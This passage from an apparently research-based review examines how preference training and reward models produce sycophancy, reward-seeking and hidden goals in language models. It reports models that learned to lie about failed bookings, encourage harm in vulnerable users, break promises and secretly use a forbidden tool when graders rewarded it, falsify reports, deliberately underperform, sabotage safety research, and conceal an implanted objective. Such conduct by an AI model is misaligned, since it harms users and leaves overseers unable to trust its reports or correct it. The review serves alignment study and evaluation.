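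Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also describes a single penalty that prevents an increase on average. Shapira and colleagues didn't test either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

The correction depends on a detector that can recognise both a false claim and an endorsement of it. Endorsements are often subtle, and training will favour the ones the detector misses. Suppose that in the running example the detector misses a quarter of the agreeing responses because they are soft endorsements. With the same penalty of 0.5, these grow from 10 to 45 percent of all responses. The detector has become another misleading proxy, because detected agreement falls from 30 to 18 percent while total agreement rises from 40 to 63 percent.

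Fein and colleagues had a related difficulty when they tried to edit reward models directly. For each bias, they found a corresponding direction in the model's internal activity and removed it. This reduced the penalties for padding and hedging with little loss of overall accuracy. For agreement, the method couldn't reduce the reward for agreeing with users who were wrong without also reducing it for agreeing with users who were right, or causing other losses.

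### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of responses. RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark, tests whether a reward model ranks good responses above bad ones in areas such as safety, reasoning and chat. It doesn't directly test whether training with a higher-scoring reward model produces a better policy.

Singhal and colleagues ran a small test of whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. They changed the reward models' training data in several ways and trained a policy with each model. On the technical questions, balancing the data by length lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70 to 62 percent, yet simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the standard one 57 percent of the time. On the conversations, adding randomly paired responses left accuracy at 80 percent,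 but the judges preferred the resulting policy only 44 percent of the time. Raychev and colleagues similarly found that more accurate reward models often produced worse policies in creative writing.

Fein and colleagues' correction for length slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. But when the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, the proportion of right answers rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Someone looking only at the benchmark would have had no reason to adopt the correction.

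Accuracy is a weak guide partly because it ignores whether a reward model's errors share a direction. Suppose 5 percent of a benchmark's questions involve a user who is wrong. A reward model that always sided with the user would lose at most 5 points on those questions, which is about the gap between first and fifth place on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Another model might lose as many points through scattered mistakes. Training against the first model would teach the policy to consistently side with users who are wrong, while many of the second model's errors would have little effect on the policy.

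Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score leaves a reward model's accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. In the running example, doubling the scores would raise agreement from 83 to 97 percent.

Checking a reward model with best-of-n on the policy's own responses takes less compute than a full training run, and it shows which responses the reward model picks from many candidates. A developer would have to repeat the check for each new policy. Fein and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 found RLHF works better when the reward model and the policy start from the same base model, so a reward model that trains one policy well may do worse with another.

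## Deployed chatbots trained on users' reactions

Most of the preference data in these audits came from hired raters. The main exception was Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. A company with a popular chatbot can collect enormous numbers of such reactions through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by asking users which of two responses is better.

### Raters and users

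Users react to answers they wanted for themselves, without the written instructions that paid raters apply to strangers' prompts, and usually without planning to check the answer. One advantage of their feedback is that they know what they meant, while InstructGPT's raters had to guess. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, add that users' feedback costs the company nothing and can help tailor answers to each person.

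But users also have a stake in the answer. Someone who describes a quarrel with their sister probably cares who was right, unlike a rater who reads about it. Users may also give feedback on an answer before they discover that it was wrong.

The model also has more information about a user than about a rater. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about which rater will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. When the judge is the user, the user's messages and any memory of earlier chats reveal something about the judge. Suppose 2 percent of judges reward a harmful answer and the rest penalise it. The harmful answer scores badly if the model has no way to distinguish the two groups, but if the prompt identifies the 2 percent, the highest-scoring policy gives the harmful answer to them alone. The exact solution of the RLHF objective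 applies to each prompt separately, so the rarity of such prompts may slow learning but doesn't change the optimum.

The training target can also shift in different ways when feedback comes from users. Developers can retrain raters or rewrite their instructions, but they have little control over what users reward. A thumbs-up is an absolute rating, like the 1-to-10 scores that Ziegler and colleagues abandoned because raters' standards shifted as the policy changed. A chatbot that gets people used to praise may also change what they reward later, as the theory of influenceable preferences predicts.

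### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's second account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes more serious behaviour, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

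OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't explain in its account what that signal measured.

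Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the earlier sycophancy example shows how such changes can combine badly. In that example, corrections scored 0.5 higher than agreement, and training lowered the rate of agreement with a false claim from 40 to 8 percent. If one change to the reward adds 0.3 to the score of agreeing responses, corrections still score 0.2 higher, and training lowers the rate to 23 percent. If two such changes are made together, agreement scores 0.1 higher than corrections, and training raises the rate from 40 to 50 percent.

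OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

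Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It is unclear how specific their warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

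OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well to it, and later said this was the wrong call. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both measured whether users liked the answers. If training had taught the model to please users at the expense of honest advice, that would have looked like an improvement in the test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

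OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish known limitations with each update. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would change how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

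### Several changes at once

The episode shows that a leading developer's normal process could approve a model that behaved in a way its own guidelines discouraged, and that users' reactions helped the model get approved. It doesn't show how much the new reward contributed, because neither of OpenAI's accounts compares models trained with and without each change. In the second account, OpenAI says that user feedback likely amplified the shift and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports on separate research that also makes memory a plausible contributor.

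People inside OpenAI seem to have been more certain. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's model-behaviour lead as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

However, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, which the reward added in April can't explain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version.

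Other uses of feedback might explain the flattery. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs data this way before, but OpenAI's first account describes teaching models with thumbs data as normal practice. In a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by ziyunli, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*) reported that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between two responses, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. They reported that early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. User feedback may therefore explain the flattery in both versions, but the public evidence can't rule out other causes.

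### When a few users reward the wrong thing

Williams and colleagues simulated users with language models, which let them study user feedback in isolation. The simulated users talked to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. DPO needs pairs of responses, so the researchers trained the model with a related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. They collected new conversations after each round of training and continued until the reward stopped rising.

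| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that felt good in the short term | To leave out the drawbacks |
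| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had been safety-trained to avoid them. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2 (up to 27 billion parameters), also became more harmful.

Every simulated user in these runs rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. The rest, whom they called "gameable", had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the prompts didn't describe these users as gullible, so other cues were enough to distinguish them.

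Williams and colleagues then tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75 percent of the total. But it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the safeguard was working.

The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter and users were both less likely to catch this than a false claim of success, since users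 would eventually have noticed a missing ticket.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the damage. Scores often didn't change even when every user in training was gameable, and when only 2 percent were, scores matched the original model's. The test prompts came from a different source than the training conversations, so they probably lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. A developer can look for it in the training conversations, but outside auditors usually can't see those.

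The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't establish how many real users would reward harmful answers. They argue that a small minority is enough to produce the effect, and they saw little sign of it fading as the share shrank. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't establish that training had taught the model to treat vulnerable people differently.

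### How people judge a flattering answer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer flattering answers. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a response that either approved or disapproved of what the poster had done.

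In the third experiment in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the approving model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When writing to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval.

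Across the three experiments, participants still rated the approving responses 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the approving model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on such ratings would reward answers that made people less willing to repair a relationship. Telling people that a response came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

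The experiments had no neutral comparison, because participants often read neutral responses as approval. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the comparison model, which condemned people whatever they had done. In the live chats, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some of the people who became more certain they were right may have been correct. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence that people's judgement got worse, because the forum supplied an outside verdict.

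*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The study gave 1,500 people choices such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either consulted a chatbot or decided alone. The standard chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet compared with deciding alone, consulting it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made their answers somewhat more accurate on tasks that had a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

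A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less than the standard one, but it didn't drive them apart compared with deciding alone. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the standard chatbot. They seemed less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that is weaker (p < 0.10).

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared extra flattery with the usual amount. People may like some validation but find more of it annoying. Investing money also threatens a person's self-image less than a quarrel does. If users' taste for flattery levels off in this way, training on their average ratings might keep flattery near its present level. But a chatbot that adapts to each user could still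 give far more flattery to the people who want it.

### Sycophancy in current products

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies and found that they approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. The human figure for those posts was zero because the posts were chosen for that judgment. According to the preprint, the models also had to give a one-word verdict, which chatbots seldom do in ordinary use. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

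GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two in the chat interface and found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less, though it still often behaved badly. The audit also found that a model behind an unchanged API endpoint reversed its behaviour within two months, so measurements of a product can go out of date without any announcement.

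Studies disagree about whether chatbots are becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. But a Stanford study did find an increase, according to Gubailovsky's article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (2026) in the Russian magazine TechInsider. Owen Queen and a colleague repeated published tests of 50 known quirks on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had almost disappeared, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy.

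Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann counted the arguments for and against a user's leaning in a first reply, while the Stanford researchers reused prompts from earlier papers. In another kind of test, the user disputes a correct answer. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reported in November that UNESCO and University College London found that popular models quickly abandon established climate facts when users dispute them.

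A model that changes its answer under pressure may lack the knowledge to answer correctly, or it may have that knowledge and defer anyway. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) used multiple-choice questions to separate these two failures. The Llama model's failures were mostly of the first kind, the Qwen model's were mostly of the second, and the GPT model's were a mixture. Better training data might fix the first kind, but a model with more knowledge can still defer to users who are wrong.

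All these studies test finished models, and developers rarely disclose how they use feedback, so the studies can't show how much of the sycophancy comes from training on users' reactions.

### Would long-term satisfaction be a better target?

OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for the sycophantic GPT-4o update and proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. There is little public evidence that this would help. OpenAI's closest measure of long-term satisfaction was whether people returned each day, and the sycophantic version did better on it. Cheng and colleagues' participants also said they were more likely to return to the approving model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, Platformer reported a large backlash from users, so some people still wanted the older model after months of use. Some users told the company that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost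 a friend.

A company could also increase usage without making its users better off. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more.

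Commercial pressure still favours usage. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5 percent by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in his December 2025 "code red" memo.

Delayed feedback should help most when users learn in the meantime whether the chatbot's response was good. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket will know that the chatbot lied about the booking. But if a chatbot talks someone out of apologising to a sister, that person may never find out that the advice was bad, and could still rate it highly a year later.

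## Tests of what trained models pursue

A chatbot that flatters its users may have acquired a habit that earned good ratings, or it may have learned to work out what its judge wants and supply it. Both chatbots could produce the same transcripts, but only the second would change its behaviour if it began to expect a different judge.

*Reward-seeking* means choosing behaviour according to what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a unit test or a monitor watching a deployed product. The CoastRunners boat had no concept of a grader, so it was not reward-seeking. A coding model that marks difficult tests as "skipped" is reward hacking, but it may do so out of habit, without any idea of a grader. A reward-seeking model can behave perfectly as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

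### Why good scores can't settle it

Suppose a grader judges 950 of 1,000 training tasks correctly. A model that does what its developers want earns full reward on only those 950, while a model that does whatever the grader rewards earns full reward on all 1,000. If the developers improve the grader until it is always right, they remove the reward-seeking model's advantage, but training still doesn't favor the model they want, because both models give the same answers and receive the same updates. The exact solution of the RLHF objective doesn't distinguish them either, since it specifies only how probable each response should be, not how the model arrives at it.

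When a model has learned the wrong goal, developers can usually add training examples in which the right goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour. One game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Moving the coin would expose the mistake and penalise it. But every new training example comes with a grader, and a reward-seeking model will also do whatever that grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, to get around this problem.

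A model's written reasoning reveals some of what it pursues, but not all. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to provoke such behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so they apparently took some of those actions without writing about the grader.

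The wording can also be obscure. OpenAI's post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3 came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work, and that researchers noticed this only after extensive manual review.

Telling the model in its prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well as a test either. Some models recognised the statement as a trap and sided with the user because they reasoned that the real graders would reward that, so a model could pass the test by seeking reward.

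### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training instead. They had a language model write thousands of fictional memos, news articles and research papers describing what graders reward. In these documents, for example, OpenAI's automatic code grader scores list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) above explicit loops. They then trained the model under study to predict this text, much as in pretraining. The documents never showed an AI responding to these preferences, so the model had no example to imitate.

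A first version of the method failed. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation requiring list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote them. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might read that graders like comprehensions and infer that users do too.

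The solution was to set the grader against somebody else. In one set of documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. In another set, they have swapped preferences. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set, give both copies the same coding tasks, and calculate

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the leadership prefers loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and the leadership prefers comprehensions)

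A simple model of the choice shows what this measures. Suppose a model follows the grader in a fraction g of cases and the leadership in a fraction d. In the rest it follows its own habits, which produce comprehensions at a rate h. The first copy writes comprehensions at a rate of g + (1 − g − d)h, and the second at a rate of d + (1 − g − d)h. Subtracting gives

grader gap = g − d

The model's habits cancel out as long as both copies have learned their documents equally well. But a model can follow its grader and still have a gap of zero, if it follows the leadership equally often.

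Rates near 0 or 100 percent have little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap as a difference in log-odds.

### The gap over a training run

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning that gave o3 its capabilities. The documents covered the grader, OpenAI's leadership, users of coding assistants, and EU law, which served as a control because it should have little influence on a coding model. The researchers tested all six pairs of these parties on three matters of coding style, which required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. They measured each copy's style on 14 kinds of coding task.

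Averaged over the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the first and last checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader. The estimated probability of a real increase was 1.000 for each. Pairings without the grader, which served as controls, changed much less, so o3 had not just become more responsive to any authority mentioned in its documents. However, the gap between users and EU law, one of the controls, probably grew too (probability 0.98).

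The increase also varied between tasks. It was clear on short Python problems, but on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the gap grew only because later checkpoints remembered the documents better. When asked directly, every checkpoint could recall whose preference was whose, but the last one mentioned the documents more often while working. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only responses whose written reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing. However, this check used few responses, because on ten of the 14 tasks the filter kept at most 1.1 percent of those from the first checkpoint. Longer reasoning didn't explain the increase either.

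Another possible explanation, only partly ruled out, is that as o3 became a better programmer, it came to associate coding style with graders more than with users or executives. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing cases where the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so. They also studied only one training run, and other runs could turn out differently.

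### Honesty that depends on the grader

Writing a comprehension to please a grader harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues ran a version of the experiment in which the documents described a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model was then given a coding task that required a restricted tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

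| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid penalties by falsifying regulatory reports.

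In one transcript, which the researchers call cherry-picked, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, which an honest answer would fail. It made the promise and used the tool without telling the user.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished at any cost. Someone who tested only the copy with this belief would have found it honest 91 percent of the time and might have concluded that it valued honesty.

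### Checking the measurement

Nobody knows in advance what o3 pursues, so Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models whose goals they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. With the grader set against users, the grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 points.

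The user-pleasing model was harder to identify. On three of the four kinds of task, it still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b had leaned further that way, so the method detected a change in the right direction. Højmark and colleagues attribute the remaining lean to weak training of this model, and their evidence is reasonable. Still, the result suggests that a change in the gap is more trustworthy than its absolute size. One set of documents may be more convincing than another, which would distort a single measurement. That flaw would affect every checkpoint, so it is less likely to cause a trend.

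A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than that one trick.

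The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't absorb the documents. Højmark and colleagues also expect that more capable models may notice the implanted beliefs and behave accordingly.

OpenAI took this study's o3 checkpoints from capability training, before any safety training, and the grader in the documents scores code automatically. The results therefore measure a pressure that preference training must offset, rather than RLHF itself. The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b suggests that some of this tendency can remain in a finished model, though only on a harmless question of style.

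### Whether later training repairs the goal

The metagaming post compares the late o3 checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released after alignment training. The researchers measured how often each version reasoned about being graded or monitored beyond what the test scenario described.

| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% |
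| Recording figures that will bring a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Answering questions when a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent on the penalty test, but misaligned actions such as deliberately underperforming rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent on the deployment test. OpenAI does not separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of its alignment training, so these figures can't show which part helped or hurt.

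Even the large improvement has more than one possible explanation. The model may have stopped basing its decisions on the grader, it may only have stopped writing about the grader, or it may have learned that graders in this kind of test reward honest figures. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only correct a reward-seeking model's beliefs about what earns reward. The model would then behave better in situations it recognised, but nobody could be sure how it would behave in others.

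OpenAI's researchers warn that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, such as mentions of its grader, may make it better at avoiding detection.

**Misbehaviour on work tasks but not in chat.** Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) examined preference training more directly. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including attempts to sabotage AI safety research. This spread from one kind of bad behaviour to others is known as *emergent misalignment*.

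Anthropic then applied RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-style evaluations but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and works over many steps. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. Williams and colleagues similarly found that safety data improved their model's benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harm it did to gullible users.

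The result is stronger evidence against narrow preference training than against preference training in general. A reward model can correct only the behaviour it scores, and chat prompts give a model little opportunity to sabotage anything. In Anthropic's experiment, safety training on a wider range of situations reduced the misalignment. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable also reduced it, apparently because the model then no longer associated cheating with disobedience.

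Capability training doesn't always have such dramatic effects. OpenAI ran two of the Anthropic study's tests on its o3 checkpoints and found no misaligned behaviour. Successful reward hacking was very rare during that part of o3's training, whereas Anthropic had chosen environments prone to it. The o3 checkpoints would break a promise to finish a task, but they did not show the malicious persona seen in emergent misalignment.

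Researchers can also use preference training to help give a model a hidden goal. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model that exploited the biases of reward models and concealed that it did, then had four teams of people investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built an open version from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate or to numbers with needless decimal places. They then used DPO to favour responses that exploited more of these biases.

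The researchers had left five biases out of the DPO data, but the model learned to exploit those too, so it had learned something closer to "do what reward models score highly" than a list of separate habits. Training it only to imitate high-scoring responses produced less of this generalisation. After a last stage of training the model not to reveal its objective, an automated interrogator almost never got it to do so, even when the interrogator already had this information.

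The researchers planted both the knowledge and the incentive, so the experiment can't show that ordinary RLHF produces such a goal. It does show that asking a model about its goal reveals little. Looking inside the model may work better, because one internal feature of the network was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the original documents. But Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the hidden goal when they found this feature, and they don't know whether it would have led an uninformed investigator to that goal.

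### Evidence that good behaviour can spread

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether training a model on good behaviour could make it better in general, just as training on one kind of bad behaviour may make it worse in general. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that made these traits hard to show, each set in one of 12 fields, such as medicine, law or engineering. In one conversation, the right response is to plan a risky firmware update in stages.

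The researchers then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. They trained one, the baseline, on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5 percent of that data with the new conversations and rewarded responses that displayed the traits. On unseen conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406.

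The more interesting comparison used 53 other evaluations, covering deception, reward hacking, safety, health and mental health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

To test how far the effect generalized, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model only on conversations about health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On a test of whether models avoid cheating at impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A separate model trained on conversations that excluded health and science improved on health evaluations.

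In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits significantly improved seven. Adding difficult ethical situations to the training data was therefore not enough, and the benefit came from what the grader rewarded.

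Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the improvement. Before the evaluation prompts, they added instructions telling the models to play either a careless or a careful medical adviser. The table gives average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Careless adviser | Careful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.395 | 0.144 | 0.483 |
| Trait-trained | 0.455 | 0.336 | 0.548 |

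The bad instructions did less than half as much damage to the trait-trained model as to the other model. The good instructions helped both about equally, so the trait-trained model had not just become harder to steer.

In a second test, the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice. The trait-trained model got worse at medicine but kept most of its good behaviour elsewhere. Its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other model. The other model had not been through reinforcement learning, which weakens the comparison. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's behaviour harder to change.

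Trait training raised the refusal rate from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment evaluations, where refusing is sometimes right, and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chat. When the researchers compared only prompts that both models had answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals don't account for the improvement.

Each conversation came with written criteria for what a good response should do and which failures it should avoid. In the paper's main text, the researchers don't identify who or what applied those criteria during training. It was presumably an automated grader, given the scale of the reinforcement learning, and nothing in the description suggests that raters compared pairs of responses. The study is therefore good evidence about rewarding a model against a written standard, but only indirect evidence about RLHF in its original form.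 The criteria also reflect OpenAI's choice of traits, which the researchers don't present as an answer to which values AI should have.

The improvements don't show what the model pursues either, because a reward-seeking model that became better at guessing what evaluators want would also improve on tests of honesty and reward hacking. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly address this with 16 evaluations built from real users' data, which should look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. This is consistent with a real but smaller change in behaviour than the full set of evaluations suggests, though these 16 may also measure different things from the rest.

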